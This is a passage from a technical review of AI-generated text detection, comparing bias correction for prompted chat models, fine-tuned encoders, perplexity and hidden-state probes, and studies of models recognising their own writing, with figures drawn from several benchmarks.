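If b is the same for every text, it shifts every score in the same direction. For example, b = −5 is a strong preference for "no". A machine text with e(x) = 3, fairly strong evidence that a machine wrote it, then has a gap of −2 and a score of 0.12. A human text with e(x) = −1 has a gap of −6 and a score of 0.002. At a cut-off of 0.5, the detector labels both as human. The machine text still scores higher, as it would without the bias, so AUROC is unaffected. Lowering the cut-off to 0.05 would separate the two.

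A collapse is a different fault, in which e(x) is about the same for every text or varies for reasons unrelated to who wrote it. The scores of human and machine texts are mixed at random, so AUROC is near 0.5 and no cut-off helps.

Both faults can produce the same labels. Bhattacharjee and Liu recorded only labels, so their data don't establish their statement that GPT-4 can't differentiate between the two kinds of text in TuringBench. GPT-4 may have ranked the articles reasonably well but had its cut-off in the wrong place, or it may have been unable to distinguish them at all.

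Trained detectors can also lean towards one label on unfamiliar kinds of writing. The best detector in *MAGE*, a fine-tuned Longformer encoder, caught 98.75% of machine texts but labelled only 38.05% of human texts correctly when tested on kinds of writing it had not seen in training. Its AUROC was still 0.93. *MAGE* then moved the cut-off using 0.1% of the data from the new kinds of writing, which for one collection meant four texts. With the new cut-off, the same classifier labelled 80.50% of machine texts and 82.88% of human texts correctly.

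Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model in the benchmark by Baidya and colleagues, gave typical scores of 0.75 to 0.80 to both human and machine texts when asked whether an AI had written them. Its AUROC was close to chance, at 0.522 on HC3 and 0.521 on ELI5. The even smaller TinyLlama leaned toward "human", with a typical score of about 0.26, and its AUROC was hardly better, at 0.565 and 0.507. Correcting either model's bias would spread its errors more evenly between the classes but barely help it tell them apart.

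### Swapping the question and subtracting the bias

Baidya and colleagues noticed that Llama-2-13B and the larger Qwen models tended to answer "no" whatever the text. A model with this bias labels nearly every passage human when asked whether an AI wrote it. They built two corrections into the software for larger open-weight models.

Their first correction, *polarity swapping*, is to ask whether a human wrote the passage, so that "no" means AI. They say this resolves the bias "structurally", but on its own it only reverses the error, because a model that answers "no" to everything will now call every text machine-written. Swapping improves the ranking only if the model's answers to the new question correlate more strongly with authorship than its answers to the old one, which is possible but has to be measured.

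The second correction, *prior subtraction*, removes the preference itself. The software runs the prompt on 50 passages, half from each collection, and averages the "yes" logits and the "no" logits separately. It then subtracts these averages from each text's logits before calculating the score. This correction needs no labels for the 50 passages.

The table shows both corrections applied to invented logits for four texts. It uses the swapped question, so "no" means AI, and the model is strongly biased toward "no".

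| Text | Logit of "yes" (human) | Logit of "no" (AI) | AI score before subtraction | AI score after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text A | 14 | 16 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Human text B | 13 | 16 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Machine text C | 12 | 16 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Machine text D | 11 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

Before subtraction, every score is above 0.5, so the detector labels both human texts as machine-written. The averages over the four texts are 12.5 for "yes" and 16 for "no". Subtracting them from text B's logits leaves 0.5 for "yes" and 0 for "no", which the softmax turns into an AI score of 0.38. Subtraction puts both human texts below 0.5 and keeps both machine texts above it, so accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. The texts are in the same order in both columns, so AUROC is 1 before and after subtraction.

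Subtracting the average puts the cut-off near the middle of the sample. Baidya and colleagues drew their sample from collections that are half human and half machine, so the middle falls roughly between the classes. If a teacher used the essays of a class in which nobody had cheated, the middle would fall among honest essays, and the detector would accuse about half the class. The sample therefore has to contain both human and machine text, and someone still has to know the proportions.

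Earlier methods avoid this by measuring the bias on an input with no content. One puts "N/A" where the text should go and records which answer the model is biased towards. But *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) found that "N/A" itself tilts GPT-J, an older open model, slightly towards one label. Random words worked better, especially when they came from the subject area and the input was about as long as a normal one. *Batch Calibration* (2023) then found a task where both kinds of placeholder failed. The model had to judge whether a sentence answered a question, and when "N/A" replaced both, it tended to answer that they matched, presumably because they were identical.

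For authorship, a neutral input may be even harder to find, because a string of random words does not look like anything a person would write. If stray characters pushed GPT-4 towards "AI" on TuringBench, gibberish might do the same, and the software would then count a reaction to the gibberish as a general preference. Real passages seem better, provided that someone controls the mixture.

### How much the corrections gained

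With both corrections, Llama-2-13B's direct answers reached an AUROC of about 0.81 on both collections. Baidya and colleagues write that their original version scored between 0.363 and 0.705, which they blame on the polarity and the uncorrected prior.

The prior can't explain the directly answered scores, because subtracting it takes the same two numbers from every text's scores and leaves the ranking and AUROC unchanged. The gain must have come from the new question, other changes to the prompt or a repaired mistake in the code. An AUROC of 0.363 points towards a mistake, because human texts usually got higher AI scores than machine-generated ones. Reversing those scores would give 0.637 without any change to the model. Baidya and colleagues don't report the effect of each change separately or print the original prompt, so the improvement shows that the first pipeline was faulty but not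 which repair mattered.

Prior subtraction can improve accuracy at a fixed cut-off. The paper doesn't give accuracy before the correction, but it reports accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 and at the best cut-off for each set of texts. The difference between the two is the accuracy lost to the remaining bias. The table gives accuracy when the models answer directly. Qwen2.5-1.5B had no correction, Llama-3.1-8B had only subtraction, and the next three models had both corrections. GPT-4o-mini used the scoring rubric and needed neither.

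| Model | HC3, cut-off 0.5 | HC3, best cut-off | ELI5, cut-off 0.5 | ELI5, best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.6% | 57.4% | 47.0% | 56.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% | 66.6% | 62.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 71.5% | 76.0% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.0% | 68.0% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.0% | 79.0% | 88.0% | 88.0% |

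For models with 7 billion or more parameters, the best cut-off never adds more than 4.5 points, and usually adds one or less. Even that is generous, because Baidya and colleagues chose the cut-off using the labels of the test texts. With the bias mostly gone, these detectors still got between an eighth and more than a third of the texts wrong. Llama-2-13B's errors on ELI5 were also fairly balanced, with 28 human texts flagged and 22 machine texts missed. These models lacked discrimination, the ability to tell human and machine texts apart.

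For the uncorrected detectors of 2023, *MAGE* allows a rough estimate that separates the effect of the cut-off from how well the detectors distinguished human from machine texts. The estimate assumes that ChatGPT had an internal score for each text, and that the scores of human and machine texts form two bell curves of equal width. ChatGPT flagged 12.03% of machine texts, which puts the cut-off 1.17 standard deviations above their average score, and 3.02% of human texts, which puts it 1.88 above theirs. The two averages are therefore about 0.70 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.69. A cut-off halfway between them would classify about 64% of the texts correctly.

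So removing the bias might have raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 54.5% to 64%. The Longformer detector averaged 90.5% on *MAGE*'s mixture of all domains and generators. If the texts were comparable, bias explains about a quarter of that 36-point gap, and weak discrimination the rest. The estimate assumes bell curves, and the share would differ for another model or dataset. On TuringBench, GPT-4's labels are too lopsided for this calculation to be of any use. Still, both the estimate and the corrected open-weight models suggest that bias made the early detectors look worse than they were, and that most of the gap would have remained without it.

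By late 2026 the strongest models had largely lost the bias on prose. In Desai and colleagues' full corpus, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly labelled the prose of 99.3% of fully human documents and 98.6% of fully AI ones. Cheaper and weaker models were still biased, some towards "human" and others towards "AI". Nemotron 3.5, an open-weight model from Nvidia, got 95.8% of the human documents right but only 56.0% of the AI ones, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got 81.8% and 91.1%. The bell-curve estimate suggests that a better cut-off would raise Nemotron's average from about 76% to about 83%, a useful gain but still far below Opus.

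## Prompted models against fine-tuned encoders

Llama-2-13B misclassified about a quarter of the texts from two collections in the benchmark by Baidya and colleagues, even with most of its answer bias removed. A RoBERTa encoder with roughly a hundredth as many parameters misclassified less than 4% on the same collections. But the encoder had been trained on tens of thousands of labelled answers from those collections, and much of its advantage disappears on texts from elsewhere.

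### How an encoder becomes a detector

RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, fills in hidden words in text rather than writing replies. Its training on a large body of text gives it a good deal of information about how English works before anyone uses it for detection.

To classify a text, the software splits it into tokens, keeps the first 512 (about 380 words) and puts a special marker in front. The encoder represents each token as a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, and updates the vectors in 12 layers. In each layer every vector takes in information from all the others, both earlier and later in the text. After the last layer, the marker's vector, h, serves as a summary of the whole text. A small new layer turns it into two numbers, one per class:

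(z_human, z_machine) = W h + b

A softmax then turns these into a probability, just as it turns a chat model's "yes" and "no" logits into a score. W and b hold only 1,538 weights. They start out random, so at first the detector is guessing. Training fixes this with labelled texts and a penalty called the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −log p(correct label)

If the detector gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. After each batch of 32 texts, the software calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This changes all 125 million weights in the encoder as well as the new layer.

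Baidya and colleagues trained the encoder with one pass over the training texts. For HC3, they set aside a tenth of the 36,968 texts to monitor progress, so the pass updated the encoder's weights about 1,040 times.

Prompting, by contrast, changes no weights, so Llama-2-13B's score for an answer depends on the instruction and on whatever the model learned about machine writing in its original training. The method used no labelled answers from HC3 or ELI5 (the bias correction used 50 unlabelled ones), so anyone can use it on the day a new model appears. Training an encoder requires a large set of texts with known authors.

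Chat models can also be fine-tuned as detectors. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared task in which one team fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on New York Times articles and machine-written counterparts, reaching an F1 score of 0.95. A group of fine-tuned DeBERTa encoders won with a perfect 1.0000.

### Tested on the collection they trained on

The table gives AUROC on HC3 and ELI5. Each trained detector was tested on held-out texts from the collection it was trained on. The prompted models answered without writing out any reasoning first.

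| Detector | Parameters | HC3 | ELI5 | Test texts (HC3 / ELI5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.999 | >0.999 | 9,242 / 5,716 |
| ELECTRA | 110 million | 0.997 | 0.998 | 9,242 / 5,716 |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 0.997 | 0.998 | 9,242 / 5,716 |
| BERT | 110 million | 0.995 | 0.994 | 9,242 / 5,716 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 184 million | 0.991 | 0.953 | 9,242 / 5,716 |
| Convolutional network | under 5 million | >0.999 | 0.998 | 9,242 / 5,716 |
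| Feature-based classifier | – | >0.999 | 0.997 | 9,242 / 5,716 |
| Prompted TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 0.565 | 0.507 | 500 / 500 |
| Prompted Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 0.522 | 0.521 | 500 / 500 |
| Prompted Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.690 | 0.664 | 500 / 500 |
| Prompted Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 0.730 | 0.751 | 500 / 500 |
| Prompted Llama-2-13B | 13 billion | 0.812 | 0.810 | 200 / 200 |
| Prompted Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 0.669 | 0.729 | 200 / 200 |
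| Prompted GPT-4o-mini | undisclosed | 0.847 | 0.909 | 200 / 200 |

The first five rows are fine-tuned encoders, which differ mainly in size and pretraining. The convolutional network is much simpler, scanning the text for telling runs of two to five tokens without using any wider context. The feature-based classifier is simpler still in one way, because people chose the more than 60 features it measures, including readability scores, the frequency of common function words, and the density of stock phrases such as "it is worth noting". XGBoost, which combines hundreds of small decision trees, then classifies the text from these features.

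Prompted models do far worse than fine-tuned encoders here. Baidya and colleagues slightly overstate the encoders' results in their abstract, which gives all of them an AUROC of at least 0.994. DeBERTa fell below that on both collections, but correcting the error hardly affects the comparison.

The simple detectors' results are more informative than the encoders'. If runs of five tokens are enough for a near-perfect score, ChatGPT's answers in HC3 must differ from the human ones in many short, repeated ways, which makes the task easy for any detector trained on examples of both. In the shared task, a team that combined style measurements with counts of words and word pairs also scored near the top of the scale, with an F1 of 0.996.

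A detector with a near-perfect AUROC also isn't necessarily ready to use. At a cut-off of 0.5, BERT's accuracy on HC3 was only 90.4%. It caught practically every machine answer, so almost all of its errors were on human answers, and it must have wrongly flagged about 19% of them. By the same calculation, RoBERTa flagged about 6% and ELECTRA about 27%. A better cut-off would prevent most of these errors.

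### Trained on one collection, tested on the other

Baidya and colleagues base their conclusion that prompting "lags far behind" on a comparison of GPT-4o-mini, which had not been trained for this task on either collection, with RoBERTa, which was tested on the same collection it had trained on. They also tested every trained detector on the collection it had not trained on, but didn't compare those results with the prompted models' results. The next table makes that comparison, with accuracy measured at a cut-off of 0.5.

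| Detector | HC3, AUROC | HC3, accuracy | ELI5, AUROC | ELI5, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.966 | 90.5% | 0.974 | 79.7% |
| ELECTRA | 0.932 | 87.9% | 0.960 | 84.9% |
| DistilBERT | 0.931 | 87.0% | 0.958 | 88.4% |
| BERT | 0.908 | 85.5% | 0.949 | 84.0% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.889 | 77.5% | 0.876 | 57.3% |
| Convolutional network | 0.843 | 68.7% | 0.830 | 71.2% |
| Feature-based classifier | 0.904 | 72.8% | 0.863 | 72.5% |
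| Prompted GPT-4o-mini | 0.847 | 76.0% | 0.909 | 88.0% |
| Prompted Llama-2-13B | 0.812 | 71.5% | 0.810 | 75.0% |

The gap is now much smaller. On ELI5, GPT-4o-mini ranked texts better than DeBERTa, the convolutional network and the feature-based classifier, and at the default cut-off only DistilBERT was more accurate, by a fraction of a point. On HC3, GPT-4o-mini was level with the convolutional network and behind all five encoders. RoBERTa still had a clearly higher AUROC than GPT-4o-mini on both datasets.

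After training on HC3, RoBERTa had an AUROC of 0.974 on ELI5 but an accuracy of only 79.7%. It ranked the answers well, but it gave far too many human answers a high score and flagged about 41% of them. DeBERTa had the same problem more severely, flagging about 85% of human answers and nearly every machine one. The feature-based classifier rarely flagged human answers but missed roughly half of the machine ones. Its AUROC was about the same as DeBERTa's, so comparing the two by AUROC alone would not show that they make opposite kinds of errors.

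GPT-4o-mini's scores are much less certain than the encoders' because it was tested on 200 texts per collection and they were tested on thousands. By the standard formula, its 95% interval is about 0.79 to 0.90 on HC3 and 0.87 to 0.95 on ELI5, while the encoders' cross-dataset scores are accurate to within about 0.01. Four of the five encoders score above GPT-4o-mini's interval on HC3, but only three do on ELI5. The benchmark therefore supports the claim that the better encoders beat a small prompted model even on an unfamiliar collection, but not a gap nearly as large as the one in the first table.

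The two collections are also similar. Both consist of answers to questions, and most of HC3 comes from the same Reddit forum as ELI5, so this is only a mild test on unfamiliar text. An encoder with more varied training would probably have done better. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a larger RoBERTa on *MAGE* and then tested it on HC3. Without any HC3 training, it averaged an AUROC of 0.988, well above GPT-4o-mini's 0.847, and caught 89.6% of the machine texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. HC3 wasn't wholly new to this encoder, though, because *MAGE* includes answers from the ELI5 forum.

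### Shortcuts in the training texts

Cross-entropy training rewards a detector for using any feature that separates the human-written training texts from the machine-generated ones, whether or not that feature has to do with authorship. Researchers call such features shortcuts, and a detector that relies on them fails on texts that lack them.

Length is the best-known example. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2024) reports that the human scientific abstracts in its test collection averaged 2,082 tokens and the machine-written ones 428. Human programs averaged 4,497 tokens and machine-written ones 487, but human summaries were shorter than machine-written ones, at 191 tokens against 410. The paper used these texts only to test existing detectors. However, an encoder trained on the abstracts could classify most of them correctly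 by checking whether the text ends before the 512-token limit, and the summaries would then mislead it. Baidya and colleagues guarded against this by pairing answers of similar length.

Matching lengths leaves other shortcuts in place. Baidya and colleagues attribute DeBERTa's collapse on ELI5 to overfitting to HC3's formal writing. That can't be the whole explanation, because most of HC3's human answers come from the same informal forum as ELI5's. DeBERTa gave human answers an average score of 0.22 in HC3 and 0.85 in ELI5. Two samples from one forum probably wouldn't differ that much in style, so the cause may be something else, such as how each collection stores spaces and punctuation. This is a guess, and testing it would mean cleaning both collections the same way and training again.

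A detector may also learn the habits of a single generator and fail on text from others, though the evidence is mixed. Baidya and colleagues had five open-weight models answer HC3 questions, and the RoBERTa trained only on ChatGPT's answers still scored between 0.976 and 0.993 on all five. But in *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for running many detectors on the same data, one RoBERTa classifier scored 0.97 on text from Llama-3 and 0.57, barely above guessing, on text from GPT-4o. In *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, a master's thesis on several generations of OpenAI and Anthropic models, David (2026) found that a detector trained on one generation may work on another even when the reverse doesn't hold.

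Testing a trained detector on an unfamiliar kind of writing hurts it most at the strict cut-offs that a school or journal would need. Shen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on nine of *MAGE*'s ten kinds of writing, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this for each kind. AUROC averaged 0.934, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the detector caught only 58.8% of machine texts, compared with 80.1% when it had trained on all ten kinds. Its scores were also nearly always extreme. Of 10,000 test texts, 99.4% scored at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, and 60.4% of the human texts were scored as near-certainly machine-written.

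A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless when false positives must be rare. To keep them to 1%, the cut-off has to be above 99% of human scores. If even a few per cent of human texts score as high as the most obvious machine texts, that cut-off will also be above most machine texts. When Shen and colleagues trained an encoder on the MIRAGE benchmark and tested it on FAID, a collection of academic writing, its AUROC was 0.920 but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 4.2%.

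Ready-made encoders do no better. In *ARB* (2026), a benchmark that compares human texts with machine versions, BERT-Defense had an AUROC of 0.21, meaning it ranked the human text as more machine-like in about four out of five human-machine pairs. At a false-positive rate of 1%, RoBERTa-Defense caught 1.9% of machine texts, and RADAR, which was trained to withstand paraphrasing, caught 66.8%.

The result reverses when the encoder is trained on suitable texts. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, had five models write peer reviews for papers submitted to two AI conferences. The ready-made *MAGE* detector, with its cut-off set for 1% false positives, caught 14.7% of GPT-4o's reviews and 7.0% of Gemini's. Shen and colleagues then fine-tuned a small RoBERTa on part of the same collection, and it caught at least 99.99% of the reviews by GPT-4o, Gemini and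 Claude at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With scores that high, the generated reviews probably share some easy giveaway, but a conference that expects reviews of this kind could still use the detector.

Few users are in that position. Shen and colleagues also adapted the encoder with only ten human and ten machine texts from the new kind of writing. Combining the adapted encoder with the original detector raised average recall at 1% from 58.8% to 69.0%, which closed about half the gap to 80.1%.

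### Prompted models on texts new to the encoders

A fairer comparison tests encoders only on kinds of text missing from their training. Plyler, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *SENTRA*, a paper about a new trained detector. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on all but one kind of writing in each benchmark, tested it on the one they held out, and averaged the results over every held-out kind and three training runs. For the last row of the table, they held out generators instead. They also prompted GPT-4o and o1, using 100 texts per kind of writing or generator to save money. The figures are AUROC.

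| Benchmark and what was new to RoBERTa | Prompted GPT-4o | Prompted o1 | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAID, kind of writing | 0.795 | 0.900 | 0.909 |
| M4GT, kind of writing | 0.654 | 0.911 | 0.882 |
| *MAGE*, kind of writing | 0.751 | 0.784 | 0.883 |
| *MAGE*, generator | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.871 |

GPT-4o trailed RoBERTa on every dataset, by 0.11 to 0.23. The reasoning model o1 matched RoBERTa on RAID and M4GT, even though RoBERTa had trained on the same eleven kinds of attack (deliberate alterations meant to fool detectors) that appear in RAID's test texts. On MAGE, whose texts are much shorter, o1 trailed by about 0.1. The small samples probably didn't distort these results much, because Plyler and colleagues ran their own detector on both the samples and the full test sets, and its scores differed by at most 0.014.

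AUROC doesn't measure how well a detector classifies text once a cut-off is chosen. Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare detectors by F1, which does, in *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark*. They had models rewrite human documents in stages until every sentence was AI-edited, then had detectors label each sentence. The detectors included Claude Haiku, the smallest of Anthropic's Claude models, working from a prompt, and AdaLoc, which was trained to find machine-written sentences inside human documents. The table gives F1 on the fully rewritten documents and the share of sentences that each detector flagged in the unedited originals.

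| Documents | Haiku, F1 | AdaLoc, F1 | Haiku, human sentences flagged | AdaLoc, human sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 0.78 | 0.45 | 8.8% | 14.9% |
| Government reports | 0.43 | 0.10 | 3.6% | 5.3% |
| News articles | 0.40 | 0.29 | 8.1% | 13.4% |
| Scientific abstracts | 0.83 | 0.11 | 46.8% | 3.3% |

On essays, reports and news, Haiku caught more of the rewritten sentences and also flagged fewer human ones, so its lead there doesn't come just from a greater tendency to answer "AI". On abstracts, however, Haiku wrongly flagged nearly half of the human sentences when it reached its best F1. These errors don't affect F1 on a document with no human sentences left.

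This is a hard test for both, since a single sentence contains little evidence and these sentences were originally written by humans. AdaLoc, though a trained detector, also does badly on text unlike its training material, which makes it a weaker comparison than the RoBERTa that Plyler and colleagues trained. Neither study includes the models of late 2026. Desai and colleagues found that the strongest of these come close to the commercial detector Pangram on prose.

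## Word probabilities and self-recognition

Training on labelled texts does not fully explain why trained detectors beat prompted chat models. Likelihood-based detectors need no labelled texts either, yet in the benchmark by Baidya and colleagues, one built on a 2019 model beat prompted models about 70 to 120 times its size. Researchers have also suggested that prompting gives poor results because a chat model's answer does not use the statistical evidence in the text, or because a model cannot recognise its own writing.

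### Reading word probabilities directly

The likelihood-based detector in that benchmark scores each text by its perplexity:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) )

The sum runs over all T tokens in the text, and P is the probability that a language model gives to token x_t after reading all the tokens before it.

If a model gives the four words of "She sat down quietly" probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.16, with one token per word, their logarithms are −2.30, −1.61, −0.69 and −1.83, which average −1.61. Changing the sign and taking the exponential gives a perplexity of 5. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among five equally likely words. Replacing "quietly" with "grudgingly", which has a probability of 0.01, doubles the perplexity to 10.

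Baidya and colleagues calculated perplexity with five small models on the full test sets of HC3 and ELI5. With GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, median perplexity on HC3 was 44.3 for human answers and 11.4 for ChatGPT's. On ELI5 it was 40.4 for human answers and 18.0 for Mistral's. The table compares the AUROC of perplexity with that of prompted models on samples of the same texts.

| Detector | Parameters | HC3 | ELI5 |
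|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.910 | 0.907 |
| Perplexity, GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.892 | 0.931 |
| Prompted Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 0.730 | 0.751 |
| Prompted Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 0.669 | 0.729 |
| Prompted GPT-4o-mini | undisclosed | 0.847 | 0.909 |

The prompted models were tested on small samples, but their standard errors are only 0.02 to 0.04, so chance can't explain the gap between GPT-2 Small and the two open-weight models. GPT-4o-mini did as well as GPT-2 Small on ELI5, but not on HC3. GPT-2 Small's perplexity scores required no training for the task. On both collections, they still did slightly better than DeBERTa, the convolutional network and the feature-based classifier when those detectors had been trained on the other collection.

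Baidya and colleagues call the low perplexity of machine text "counter-intuitive", although DetectGPT and other likelihood-based detectors rely on it. Detection also depends on how the probabilities are used. When the team subtracted a small model's log-probability for each text from a larger model's, the result was no better than chance on HC3 (0.50) and weak on ELI5 (0.69). This may be because a subtraction of this kind cancels most of the difference between human and machine text. On HC3, the median perplexity of human answers is 40% lower under GPT-2 XL than under GPT-2 Small, and that of machine answers is 44% lower.

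Question-and-answer texts from two older generators also make the method look better than it is. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), Quaremba, Yan and colleagues tried plain likelihood scoring on 16 test sets, and its AUROC ranged from 0.43 to 0.89. It scored 0.58 on news and 0.69 on text from GPT-4. Binoculars, which compares the probabilities of two models, did better on most sets but still ranged from 0.49 to 0.97. Word probabilities are therefore good evidence on some texts but useless on others, where even a prompted model that used them perfectly would fail.

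### Why the verdict may ignore them

A chat model calculates the same sort of probabilities whenever it reads a passage. At each token it produces a probability for every possible next token, but the software normally discards these because the next token is already there. The model gives its verdict later, at the position after "Answer:". At that position it can draw on the passage's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token in each of its layers. The probabilities are not available there because the model calculates them after its last layer and never reads them back.

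To use word probabilities as evidence, a model would have to estimate internally how improbable each word was under its own predictions, average this over hundreds of words, and associate a low average with the answer "AI". A model could learn to do this, but general training to predict text and follow instructions does little to encourage it. A model can more easily rely on descriptions of machine writing in its training data, which mention traits such as stock phrases and tidy conclusions.

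The benchmark doesn't prove this happened, because it compares the answers of one set of models with the word probabilities of another. A stricter test would compare Llama-3.1-8B's answers with its own probabilities on the same texts. But the size of the model that supplied the probabilities made little difference, so Llama's own would probably have worked about as well as GPT-2's.

### What the hidden states contain

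The probabilities are only one product of the hidden states, and researchers can also examine the hidden states themselves. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier fitted on a model's hidden states while the model's own weights stay fixed. The difference between a probe and a prompted answer is easiest to see in how each uses the last hidden state, h. The model's preference for "yes" over "no" is

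z_yes − z_no = (w_yes − w_no) · h + a constant

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. The model learned the weights w_yes and w_no during its general training. A linear probe instead calculates v · h + c, where v and c are fitted on texts labelled human or machine. Both methods use h but can weight its numbers differently. The probe can therefore detect an effect of authorship on h that barely changes (w_yes − w_no) · h and so has little influence on the model's answer.

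Quaremba and colleagues found that authorship leaves a trace in a model's hidden states. They ran texts through Llama-3-8B, took the hidden state of the last token in every layer, and compressed its 4,096 numbers to 100. They fitted a linear classifier for each layer on 1,500 texts and averaged the layers' scores. AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 on all 16 test sets. More complicated probes did worse, which suggests that a linear boundary is the right way to separate the two classes.

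The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.93 when tested on a kind of writing, language, generator or task that they had not trained on, against 0.84 for a RoBERTa encoder fine-tuned on the same texts. They needed only 10 to 100 labelled texts to come close to their best scores.

Hidden states seem to hold more information about whether a text is machine-generated than perplexity does. On four test sets that vary the writing task, such as summarising or extending a paragraph, the probes scored between 0.90 and 0.98, while plain likelihood scored between 0.43 and 0.52, roughly the same as guessing. Quaremba and colleagues also found that the hidden states of machine texts vary along fewer directions than those of human texts, and suggest this as a reason the two are so easy to separate.

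None of their 16 baselines is a prompted verdict, so their study doesn't show how much of this information reaches the model's answers. *Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, although it tests whether a model can tell that it wrote a text itself. It compares models' prompted answers with classifications based on the same models' hidden states. For each model, the researchers collected hidden states from its own texts and from another source, and found the main directions along which each group varies. They then assigned a new text to the group whose directions captured more of its hidden state. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The "all sources" columns average four comparisons, with text from humans, ChatGPT and two other models.

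| Model | Own or human, prompted | Own or human, hidden states | All sources, prompted | All sources, hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2 | 99.5 | 39.4 | 83.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 | 67.3 | 48.7 | 66.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 63.6 | 98.3 | 48.8 | 88.0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models have an "implicit territorial awareness" that gets lost when they reduce their hidden state, which is thousands of numbers, to the probability of a word. The gap is real, but "awareness" overstates the finding. Their method needs labelled texts from both sources, as trained detectors do. It then edits the hidden state to make the model give the answer the method has already chosen, so the better answers in the table come from the classifier.

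A hidden state also records a text's topic and punctuation, so a classifier fitted on it can take the same shortcuts as any other trained detector. The small convolutional network separated HC3 almost perfectly too, so near-perfect accuracy isn't evidence that a model already held information about who wrote each text.

At least in open-weight models with about 8 billion parameters, the hidden states contain this information but the answers mostly don't use it, which helps explain why prompting did so badly with these models. A better prompt may not bring the information out, because researchers needed labelled examples to find it. Outside researchers can't run the same comparison on the strongest models, which are closed, because their makers don't release hidden states.

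### Whether a model knows its own writing

Self-recognition is a narrower skill than telling machine text from human text, but there is a statistical reason to expect models to have it. Likelihood-based detectors work best when they use the probabilities of the model that wrote the text, so each model has better evidence about its own writing than about any other model's.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) had five chat models read answers to the same 20 prompts, some their own and some by the others. Each model's entropy, its uncertainty about the next token before seeing it, was lowest on its own answers. In a larger set of models, this effect was absent at about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion, equivalent to choosing among 10% to 33% fewer equally likely tokens. Software can easily measure this difference, but a model asked "Did you write this?"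 may not be able to use it.

Early studies disagreed on whether chat models can recognise their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that the models had some ability to tell their own texts from those of people and other models, and that fine-tuning could make them very good at it. Models that were better at recognising their own texts also tended to prefer them. Davidson and colleagues (2024) used different prompts and found no consistent self-recognition. Their models picked the answer that seemed best, regardless of who wrote it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises both studies and a third that found mixed results, with some models clearly above chance.

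The two findings may be compatible. A model that picks the text it rates highest will appear to recognise its own writing whenever it rates that writing highest. To separate recognition from preference, a study would need texts that the model wrote but rates poorly.

Zhou and colleagues confirm that models are much better at picking which of two texts they wrote than at judging whether they wrote a single text, which is the task when a teacher has one essay to check. A general reluctance to claim authorship doesn't affect the choice between two texts, because the model has to pick one.

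*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer models on single texts, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500, then judged whether it had written each of the 1,000 texts of each length. Always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time, because each model had written only a tenth of the texts. The models averaged 82.1% accuracy on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. One model scored 11.4% on the long texts, so it must have claimed nearly all of them. That model was presumably Gemini, the only one that mostly answered "yes" at that length.

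When Bai and colleagues asked the models to choose a text's writer from a list of all ten, the models were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On the long texts, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written 40% of the texts. The models' written reasoning suggests that they associate good writing with these two families, which resembles the preference for the "best" answer that Davidson and colleagues saw.

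GPT-5's reasoning shows two other obstacles. In one case it leaned towards "no" to avoid claiming authorship without certainty, so its answer reflected caution more than a judgement of style. In another it ruled out GPT-5 as the author on the grounds that GPT-5 had not been released. A model's training data mostly predates its release, so it contains many texts attributed to older models and hardly any attributed to the model itself.

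The results from late 2026 fit this explanation. Desai and colleagues had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five strong models to name the company behind each text without a list to choose from. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for texts from the three largest American labs. It leaves out DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which never identified its own lab's texts as DeepSeek's.

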